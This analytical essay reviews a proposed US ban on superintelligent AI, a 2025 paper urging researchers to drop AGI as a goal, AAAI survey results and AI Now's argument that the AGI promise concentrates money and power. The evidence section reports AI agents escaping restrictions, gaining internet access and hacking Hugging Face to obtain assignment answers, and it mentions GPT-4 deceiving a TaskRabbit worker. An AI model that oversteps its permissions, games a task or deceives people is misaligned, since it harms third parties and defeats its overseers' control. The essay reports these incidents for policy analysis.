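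The clause about easy modification would have helped the prosecutor, because Astra did far better on ARC Prize's puzzle games when it could carry its reasoning from one step to the next. If its standard score falls short of human performance and the higher score does not, a fairly simple change in how people run the model could move it from legal to illegal. Rebecca Johnson's question about which humans the law refers to also applies here, since "human" performance could mean that of the average adult, a trained professional or the best in the world. Under the institute's definitions, it means all humans.

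The later text's wording, "most domains or tasks", at least suggests counting, but someone must first decide what to count. Suppose a court counted Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. A system that equals a well-educated adult in nine of them but has no long-term memory falls short of AGI on their scale. Under the September summary it would still be an illegal superintelligence, since nine domains out of ten are surely a broad range, so the summary sets a lower bar for superintelligence than Hendrycks and colleagues set for AGI. Under the later text, the system would be legal if it only equalled the adult, but illegal if it did slightly better in six of the nine.

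The new department would enforce the ban with advice from its board, but prosecutors would still have to persuade a court before anyone went to prison. US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a defendant would probably challenge this definition on that ground. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a company could discover in testing that it had unintentionally built an illegal system. Reviewing plans before development would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

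The bill also refers to "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, and that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Whether the bill would ban systems with these characteristics or treat the characteristics as warning signs matters a great deal. GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker in 2023, so a ban on every system able to deceive people would extend to models far below AGI. The characteristics would be much easier to defend as a list of signs for inspectors to investigate.

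Sanders and Casar do not propose any limit on what companies may say about AI. Cedar, the imaginary laboratory that stops training but not advertising, could keep its advertising unchanged. But a laboratory that was still training models would have a strong reason not to announce that it had matched or surpassed human intelligence, since the announcement could become evidence against it. A research restriction could therefore also reduce overclaiming, but it would discourage true claims too. A company that believed its model had reached that level would have a reason to keep quiet and to choose tests on which the model did badly.

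### The evidence for the ban, and the objections

The main harm that Sanders and Casar cite is loss of control. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained internet access on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that this happened during a safety exercise, and that the agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The sponsors also point to similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta.

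This is much better evidence than the Future of Life Institute had in 2023, when its warning about loss of control depended on systems that did not yet exist. The agents did their damage without being superintelligent by the institute's definition, so the incidents are a good argument for inspecting existing systems and removing dangerous capabilities, and perhaps for the pause. They support the permanent ban less directly, because the case for it also assumes that companies would have even less control over more capable systems. That is plausible, but better methods of control might also arrive in time, and a permanent ban makes no allowance for them.

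The press release also quotes some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". Gebru and colleagues' objection to the phrase "powerful digital minds" also applies to these quotations, because they make the incident sound like a conspiracy. But the break-in happened, and Hugging Face had reason to want it stopped, whether or not the agents had anything like minds.

Sanders and Casar also present the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Their point about enforcement is fair, since each company would decide when its own promise took effect. However, the companies did not promise to accept a permanent ban.

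Sanders also objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". The bill would take some decisions away from those executives but leave them their money, data and computers. It could even strengthen the largest firms if smaller firms could not afford to satisfy the department. Sanders has proposed other measures against the concentration of wealth. In June 2026, Cappelletti reports, he introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

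Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Bender's suspicion that warnings about AI are really advertisements does not fit these two very well, because they are asking Congress to outlaw a goal of their own industry. But a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

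The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar responded to this kind of worry by pointing out that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he too was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His answer works for a narrow program that reads scans, but less well for a large general model that helps chemists as well as lawyers, because the pause would stop anyone from training a better one. The strength of ITIF's objection therefore depends on how much of the medical benefit comes from general models.

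The administration's main objection is competition with China. Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In the same week he proposed using that word for all AI, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry also oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous systems will require cooperation with China, and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union as a precedent. That treaty shows that two hostile governments can agree, but inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can establish what an unreleased model can do. A limit on computation would be easier to check, because training above the limit would require a lot of hardware and electricity.

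Not everyone who fears superintelligence supported the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill had no number when the sponsors released the text, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. Forkast had said that in substance it was "more a legislative marker than a near-term threat", noting that it had no cosponsors. Sanders was still asking for a vote after the November midterm elections. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that he called AI a "national emergency" in a speech to the Senate. Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so he and Casar will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

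Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That is consistent with the institute's 64%, although people who see a risk may not support a particular law. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a similar bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.

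### A number in place of a word

The bill's definition is a problem because people disagree about what counts as matching or exceeding human ability. A law or an agreement between laboratories could instead limit a model's score on a standard measurement.

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

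A limit of this kind would avoid most of the arguments about the word "superintelligence". Two laboratories that ran the same test on the same text could compare their models' results, whatever either believed about AGI. The limit would also measure the finished model, whereas the bill's 10²⁵ operations measure only the computation used to train it. A limit that laboratories agreed among themselves would not satisfy Casar, who objected in September to voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. He said that such an approach "is not how this works in any other industry".

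But predicting text is only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous. A laboratory could also game the measurement, for instance by making a model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test without weakening its other skills.

The limit might also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or using a computer without making it any better at predicting text. Breaking into another company's servers takes similar skills, so the danger that Sanders and Casar cite could increase while a model's perplexity stayed within the agreed limit.

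## The 2025 paper asking researchers to drop AGI as their goal

A year before Sanders and Casar called for limits on what laboratories build, sixteen researchers made a milder request, asking their colleagues to aim at something other than AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad "north-star" goal, meaning a single distant aim that sets the direction for a whole field.

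Two of the authors worked at Google and two at Hugging Face, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that the computer scientist Talia Ringer had proposed the project in spring 2023, around the time of the pause letter. The group addressed technical researchers because it thought they had a special duty to help others tell hype from reality.

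The paper does not define AGI. Its appendix collects nineteen definitions and related accounts by other people, including Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

### A shared word for different aims

When people all use the term "AGI", they seem to agree on a goal, so nobody asks where they disagree. The paper calls this the "illusion of consensus". Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, gives an example from a conversation between Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first defined AGI as AI that could do anything a person can do at a computer, but better. After weakening this definition several times, they settled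 on systems that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs", a description that Salvaggio says could apply to calculators and automatic telephone switchboards.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't see disagreement over what AGI means as a problem in itself. They cite an argument that disagreement about the meaning of privacy has helped the concept adapt to new technology. In their conference slides, they say that contested ideas are no problem "unless people ignore these tensions".

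Some AI researchers have acknowledged the disagreements over AGI. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on language processing, deliberately left the term undefined. It found that 58% thought AGI should be an important concern for their field, and it concluded that people in the field knew how controversial the subject was. The illusion of consensus is probably stronger among outsiders. In January 2025, SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, told Donald Trump at the White House that AGI would arrive within his term. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wondered what listeners thought Son meant.

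A related trap, "presuming value-neutrality", is to treat a goal as purely technical when it depends on a judgement about what matters. The authors compare intelligence to health, since anyone who defines either must decide which conditions or abilities are desirable. One of their examples is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg (who had suggested the name AGI) and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Legg and Hutter score an agent π by adding up its performance in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

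Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a million times less. Nursing a confused patient takes far more bits to describe than a simple game, so skill at nursing hardly affects the score. Mathematicians have good reasons to favour simplicity, but a nurse might want very different weights, and no experiment could prove that choice wrong.

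### Claims that are hard to test

The authors think a vague goal also "supercharges" bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. They criticise a team that took a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". The team used an everyday word without showing that the model did what people do when they imagine things.

They also accuse AI researchers of confusing engineering with science. An engineer wants to know whether a system works, while a scientist wants to know whether it works for the reason a theory gives. Salvaggio compares this to a bridge that bears a heavy load, which is a success but does not confirm a theory that bridges understand gravity. Similarly, a chatbot that writes well is an engineering achievement, which may or may not support a theory about general intelligence.

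A third confusion is between exploring data and testing a hypothesis. Suppose a team runs a new model through 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck alone. The chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This does little harm if the team says it was exploring, but it is misleading if the team presents the lucky test as the one it had planned. Doing so is easier when the goal is AGI, because almost any test could be relevant.

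"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. Developers incur it when they say a system will be general and put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, such as doing many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data, or accepting many kinds of input. A system can be general in one of these senses but not another. For example, a program that accepts text, pictures and sound might only sort them by topic.

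In a more practical example, Mitchell told Hendrix that developers train a model on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, then call this mixture "general" without examining what is in it. This makes it hard for them to predict how the model will behave. They have to deal with the problem they put off when someone needs to test the system for a real job, which is the difficulty Gebru and Torres described. Salvaggio sees the same habit of putting problems off in energy policy, where some experts accept rising consumption now in the hope that AGI will solve climate change later.

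Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the paper's section on bad science exists independently of AGI, but that the vague language of AGI makes each one much worse. The authors support this causal claim with reasoning and examples rather than measurements. They could have compared papers that invoke AGI with papers that do not, to see which had vaguer hypotheses or results that were harder to reproduce. They make a stronger case that AI research is often careless than that dropping AGI as a goal would improve it.

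### Who chooses the goal

A "goal lottery" occurs when money, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that has too little scientific, practical or social merit. The authors' main example is OpenAI's definition of AGI by "economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid work such as looking after a sick parent, however much that work matters to the people involved. They also blame the pursuit of record scores on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers money and reputation even when the scores poorly predict how a system performs in use.

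Luck has affected methods as well as goals. The paper cites the argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware happened to be available. Researchers had neglected it for decades, and at one stage the industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. This history is a good reason to support several approaches at once. But deep learning deserved its success, so a goal that luck or money has favoured is not necessarily bad.

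The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is shutting out people who could help choose better goals. The authors recall that photo software from large technology companies labelled Black people as gorillas, and they say the problem persisted more than eight years after it became public. For AGI, they cite OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which reportedly ties AGI to a profit target. They doubt that such a target will lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities.

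They also think AGI makes it easier to ignore other disciplines. A laboratory that claims its model can replace doctors may see no need to consult them. Salvaggio told Hendrix that the field selects for people who believe in AGI, because they have to take it seriously before they want to work on it, and the field then rewards those who accept its premises. Mitchell, who used to work for an assistive technology company where the goal was to help people and AGI was irrelevant, complained that the pursuit of AGI pushes such work aside.

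The authors write that even the best universities have only a fraction of the computing power many companies use, which gives companies an advantage in setting the agenda. The AI Now Institute has argued more fully that the promise of AGI concentrates money and power.

### Three recommendations and no prohibition

The authors recommend that researchers describe their goals in highly specific language, pursue many goals by many routes, and include more communities and disciplines when choosing goals. They leave most of the practical details open. The following examples show what an institution might do under each recommendation.

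| Recommendation | A laboratory | A funder | A conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific goals | Names the task, the users and the error rate it is aiming for | Pays for a stated result instead of "progress towards AGI" | Asks authors which hypotheses they chose before the experiment |
| Many goals and approaches | Reserves some computing power for methods other than its main one | Divides grants and computing time among rival approaches | Accepts good work that sets no benchmark record |
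| Wider inclusion | Consults nurses before deciding what a nursing tool should do | Gives data annotators and affected communities a say in its priorities | Recruits reviewers from psychology, medicine and other fields |

None of this would forbid any research. Alder, the imaginary laboratory that trains ever larger models and says they are nearly AGI, could list forty specific abilities as its goals and train exactly the same models. The authors don't forbid the word "AGI" either, and Blili-Hamelin said he was surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful". The authors therefore ask for much less than Gebru and Torres, who urged researchers to stop trying to build AGI altogether.

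The paper comes closest to proposing a restriction when it suggests that the field could distribute computing power more evenly among different goals, instead of putting most of it into the pursuit of AGI. If the largest companies did this, their biggest training runs might have to shrink. But those companies own the computers, and the paper proposes no way to make them share. A public funder could apply the advice only to its own money and machines.

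If researchers still want one overarching goal, the authors suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This seems at least as vague as AGI, and most laboratories could adopt it without changing anything, since OpenAI's mission already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The authors reply that people already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers, and that democratic deliberation could help settle what counts as a benefit. That answer is reasonable for existing products, but it gives less help to someone choosing between research programmes that may take twenty years to produce results.

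### Whether a better definition would be enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider at length the alternative of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. Their best example is a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who graded systems separately on how well they perform and how many tasks they can do, in the style of the standard levels for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this avoids some of the traps and admit they cannot rule out better attempts.

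The authors still reject keeping AGI as the goal. People often want it because it offers the field one grand vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The authors also think "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that interested parties will use AGI to ask for more power and resources, however carefully researchers define it.

Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition of AGI later in 2025. Other people can calculate and dispute their ten-domain score, which makes it a good answer to the complaint that AGI has no definite meaning. But the score still depends on a value judgment, because someone had to decide how much each domain should count. GPT-5 scores 57% when the domains are weighted equally. If we leave out long-term memory storage, where it got zero, the score rises to 57/90, or 63%. If we give that domain 30% of the total and divide the rest equally,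 the score falls to 44%. A clinic that wants an assistant to remember its patients has reason to give memory more weight, while someone who only wants help with a proof may not care.

The authors were also sceptical of the ARC puzzles, the benchmark behind ARC Prize's tests. In January 2025 they described it as unsolved, and they expected it to become another heavily publicised contest for record scores. They would probably approve of how ARC Prize handled GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on a later version, because ARC Prize reported a specific result without calling the model AGI.

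Another defence of AGI is that even a vague goal can inspire ambitious science. Salvaggio answers that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems to work on. This deals with the need for inspiration, but a defender could add that scientists often make progress on things they cannot define. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, for example, but they still worked out the structure of DNA. They did it by testing specific claims about a molecule, which is the kind of research the authors want. A vague goal does less damage when researchers make precise claims along the way.

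The success of general-purpose models is a harder objection to answer. Developers trained language models to predict text, and the same models could also translate, write software and solve mathematical problems that experts find hard. A funder who insisted on a specific use in advance might have rejected this work. OpenAI also made AGI its mission before building its best-known models, which is some evidence that the goal can motivate useful work.

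But predicting text is itself a specific objective with a measurable error, and a laboratory could have pursued it without believing in AGI. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is mixed evidence. It is a specialised system and a great scientific success, but it came from DeepMind, whose founders wanted to build AGI. The paper doesn't call for an end to building general-purpose models, and the record of these laboratories is a strong argument for continuing to build them. It is a weaker argument for making AGI the main goal of the whole field.

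### What AI researchers told AAAI

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of its community (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses. About two thirds of respondents came from academia and 19% from corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

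*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report's main findings on AGI. Most respondents (77%) put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which the other 23% preferred. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" (using more computing power and data) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

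Most also opposed a halt. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and that 82% wanted any privately developed AGI to be under public control. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), the majority either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. Some of them might therefore have accepted a halt they thought could be enforced.

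If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them (77 + 70 − 100) put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first and also opposed a halt. This is close to the position of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want different priorities without a ban. But the 77% does not show how many respondents wanted to drop AGI as a goal. Almost everyone wants an acceptable balance, so someone who hoped to build AGI safely could easily have chosen that option too. Salvaggio therefore goes too far when he takes the 77% as a sign that most experts share his view that AGI distracts from better goals. The title of his article also goes beyond the 76%, which concerns whether one method will produce AGI, not how soon AGI will arrive.

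These percentages may come from a small sample, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 77% is a share of about 150 to 260 people.

The report also has a chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Only 36% of respondents answered its questions. Of these, 79% disagreed that the public image of AI matches reality, and 74% said that hype drives the direction of research. This supports the paper's concern about goal lotteries, but respondents were asked in what way the mismatch was "hindering AI research", which assumes that it was. They also chose to take part, a limitation the chapter acknowledges. Most (78%) wanted AI researchers to organise fact-checking of claims about AI,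 which would not change the research itself.

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, asking 4,260 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 5.1% named hype, 3.9% the concentration of power and 3% existential risk. So although many researchers dislike hype, few consider it the worst problem with AI. Tech Brew (2025), apparently covering the same survey, reported that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want speed. That fits the paper's argument that the idea of AGI affects people's priorities, though enthusiasm for AI might equally explain both beliefs.

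These figures are old, since AAAI published them before OpenAI released GPT-5 and well before GPT-6 Astra. The doubts about scaling now look weaker, but developers have also improved their training methods, so it is hard to say how much of the progress comes from scale alone. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a later discussion of AGI between Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, but three people are too few to update the survey's figures.

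In March 2025 Mitchell told Hendrix that organisations would soon declare that they had reached AGI, if only because of the money already spent on it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that the AGI era had begun. Mitchell advised policymakers to set such declarations aside and ask what the technology should be useful for, and what its makers would have to demonstrate for each use.

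## The AI Now Institute's case that the promise of AGI concentrates money and power

The AI Now Institute claims that the goal of AGI attracts money, which is nearly the reverse of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' worry that money decides which goals researchers pursue. In *Artificial Power*, the institute's report on the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) describe a process in which each step makes the next one easier.

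Companies promise AGI without defining it. Investors who believe them fund them and wait years for a profit, while the companies spend the money on chips and data centres. Only a few firms own enough of these, so other AI developers come to depend on them. Governments that fear losing a race to AGI then offer the industry land, electricity, contracts and light regulation, which supports another round of spending.

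All five steps could happen without the promise of AGI causing any of them. It is fairly easy to show concentration with figures but much harder to establish what caused it.

Most of the history comes from *AI Generated Business*, a report by the technology journalist Brian Merchant that AI Now published in December 2024. A third account of AGI and investment, by the researcher Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, also cites Merchant's report, so the three accounts are not independent.

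### How a promise buys time

In 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. He replied, "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman said he really believed it.

Simple arithmetic shows why an investor might accept this. Suppose an investor thinks that a company has a 2% chance of building AGI, and that AGI would make it worth $10 trillion:

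0.02 × $10 trillion = $200 billion

That is more than OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024. A bad year for sales would hardly change the result, because sales are weak evidence about the 2% chance. But the investor has no good evidence for either number, and someone who put the chance at 0.1% would calculate only $10 billion.

Merchant argues that OpenAI talked about AGI most when it needed money. Altman says its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. In February 2018 the company announced that Elon Musk was leaving and that it was looking for more funders, and two months later it published the charter that made AGI its mission. In July 2019 it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, with AGI in the headline, and promised a tool that "combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". In July 2024, as business customers grew impatient,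 it drew up a five-level scale of progress to share with investors, with the top level being AI that could do the work of a whole organisation.

Merchant concedes that OpenAI and Microsoft did not explicitly mention AGI when they announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, so the biggest deal in this history does not fit his pattern well. He also counts an occasion in May 2024 when OpenAI was in trouble because the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. If scandals, restructurings and slow sales all count as crucial moments, almost any mention of AGI will fall near one. A better test would count the mentions in all of OpenAI's announcements and check whether they cluster around fundraising.

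Merchant gives a second reason for the investors' patience. US interest rates stayed near zero for seven years after the financial crisis, and investors grew used to backing companies that lost money year after year, such as WeWork and Uber, even though Uber never promised AGI.

### Why the promise is hard to check

Investors stayed patient even after interest rates rose, which cheap money cannot explain. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests that some promises last longer because nobody can test them. Ordinary hype rises quickly and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" relies on promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, which makes it "nearly impossible to verify in the present".

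A company that promises AGI can change its definition of AGI, the use it has in mind, the date it expects to succeed or the way it expects to make money. If its model fails at office work, the company can say that it was aiming at science, and if it earns nothing this year, it can say that the returns will come once AGI exists. A company that promises a better insulin can't excuse failure so easily, because it is clear whether the drug controls patients' blood sugar.

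Predicted dates for AGI vary a lot. Shane Legg of DeepMind said in 2011 there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which could mean less than six years or more than twenty. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and in June 2025 Demis Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks such forecasts are useful to the industry because they make AGI seem close enough to be urgent but distant enough to excuse present failures.

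However, four people giving different dates differs from one person repeatedly moving a date. Anyone can check a dated forecast when the time comes, if people agree on what would count as AGI. The promise of AGI is therefore hard to disprove mainly because the term has no agreed definition, and a published test such as Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain score would remove much of that difficulty.

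The paper is theoretical. It interprets statements by industry leaders but does not measure whether investors responded to them. It also wrongly dates the 2023 pause letter to six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May, when the letter came out nearly eight weeks before the testimony.

Claims about existing systems can be hard to check too. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected that Anthropic's limits on the release of its Claude Mythos model in spring 2026 kept independent experts from evaluating the company's claims about it. She made the objection in comments to the Guardian, which the institute lists in its *Related Press*. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for the limits, but they still prevented independent evaluation.

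### The money, and who gets it

Five companies (Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) put about $342 billion into AI and data centres in 2025, according to the research institute Data & Society (2026). Venture capital investment in AI start-ups has also grown, and Merchant cites OECD figures showing that it rose worldwide from $31 billion in 2015 to $98 billion in 2023. He adds that AI took half of all US venture capital in the third quarter of 2024, up from 15% in 2017, but the chart he cites appeared in mid-July and so can hardly cover that quarter.

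*AI's False Gods* (2025), the AGI chapter of the AI Now Institute's report, claims that the big technology firms have funded the boom at "many orders of magnitude" more than traditional venture capital. That is an exaggeration. The firms' $342 billion is about 3.5 times the $98 billion that venture capitalists invested two years earlier, and one order of magnitude would be ten times. But AI Now is right that the firms are spending more.

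They also sell much of what the start-ups need. Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet, so they earn money from an AI developer even if the developer never makes a profit. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) therefore describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the firms best placed to win the AI race. According to Merchant, for example, Microsoft provided much of its investment in OpenAI as credit for its own cloud service, which it required OpenAI to use. Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's sales and the right to put OpenAI's technology in its own products, so it stood to gain from almost any outcome.

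New companies can still enter the market. Three of the six main players that Brennan and colleagues name (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) did not exist before December 2015. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft, Anthropic on Amazon and Google, and the world's richest man backed xAI.

Data centres use 4.59% of all energy in the United States, twice their share in 2018, according to AI Now. That figure looks right for electricity but much too high for all energy, which includes petrol and heating fuel. AI Now also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' demand for power would grow by 160% by 2030. One very large data centre that drew 1,000 megawatts all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.2% of US electricity.

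### What the boom does to the economy

Data & Society attributes almost all US economic growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in data centres, but considers generative AI's long-term economic effects unsettled.

A figure like this can mislead if it leaves out imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so economists add investment and then subtract imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $70 of that pays for imported chips, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $30. Looking at investment alone therefore overstates how much the US economy depends on the boom.

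AI Now warned in 2025 that trouble in AI would also hurt investors who had never chosen to put money into it, because seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Brennan and colleagues called the boom a bubble, noting that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and was valued at $300 billion.

### What governments give

AI Now calls the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Its examples from 2025 include sixteen federal sites that the Department of Energy picked out for data centres, and an order to expand coal mining that cited AI's demand for electricity. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) adds government purchases of AI for the military and surveillance, faster construction permits, and weak antitrust enforcement. Outside the US, AI Now cites a €20 billion European Commission plan for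 computing centres and about €110 billion in investment pledges that France announced in February 2025.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so, which makes the pollution from data centres seem justified. AI Now objects that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, whereas those promoting AGI don't, because the machine is supposed to work out the answer.

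But governments also help the industry because of rivalry between countries, which predates the promise of AGI. According to AI Now, companies have warned of an AI race with China since the mid-2010s, and they used this argument against a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. Both campaigns came before the boom in generative AI. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on an ambitious AI programme, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme failed, and AI Now presents it as a warning about AGI, but it is also evidence that rivalry can lead governments to fund AI even when AGI is not yet a familiar idea.

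The government has not always given the industry what it wants. Limits on chip exports to China and other countries closed markets to Nvidia and Oracle, and US courts have found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology.

### Whether the promise caused the concentration

A rival explanation is that AI attracts money because larger models work better and people want to use them. Brennan and colleagues provide some evidence for this when they write that the big firms moved quickly to hire talent and extend their advantages around 2012, once it became clear that more data and computing power produced substantial gains. OpenAI did not make AGI its official mission until 2018.

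Researchers at OpenAI later measured those gains. In a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the computing power used to train it rises. With a well-chosen model size, the relationship is roughly:

error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much. A company that wants the best model has to spend far more than its rivals for a modest lead, and few can afford to. This would concentrate the industry even without the promise of AGI.

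The timing of investment also fits customer demand better than it fits the promise of AGI. OpenAI had been promising AGI for more than four years when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Venture investment in generative AI then rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $17.8 billion in 2023, according to the OECD figures that Merchant cites. By September 2024 OpenAI had a million paying business users. Some customers were benefiting, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that generative AI made call-centre staff 14% more productive.

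OpenAI's revenue at the time can't fully explain its valuation, though. In June 2024 its annualized revenue was $3.4 billion, so its later valuation of $157 billion was about 46 times that. A partner at the investment firm Sequoia calculated that the industry would need $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending. Investors must have been betting on something much bigger, but the valuation alone doesn't show whether it was AGI or just very successful office software.

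In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as capable as leading American ones that had needed far fewer resources. If companies were building data centres only because good models required them, they might have cut their plans. Instead, OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, a data-centre venture planned to reach $500 billion. AI Now sees this as proof that the industry had committed itself to scale. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that more efficient AI would bring "exponentially more demand", and a company that expected this would also have kept building.

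The promise of AGI probably mattered most at the start, when OpenAI had no product and Microsoft gave it $1 billion anyway. The goal also pushed up spending, because OpenAI's leaders thought AGI required that much money. The promise of AGI explains less about the $342 billion that five established companies spent in 2025, since they had large profits and cloud customers. It may better explain why so much money went into one line of research, the goal lottery that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. A company that only wanted to sell office software could have put more of its money into smaller, specialised models.

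### What AI Now asks for

AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* has dozens of proposals, mostly about who owns AI, how organisations use it and who pays for it. This focus suggests that the institute does not expect restricting the promise of AGI to solve the whole problem.

| Area | Examples | Effect on research | Effect on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models); stop chip designers investing in AI developers | Changes who can pay for it | None |
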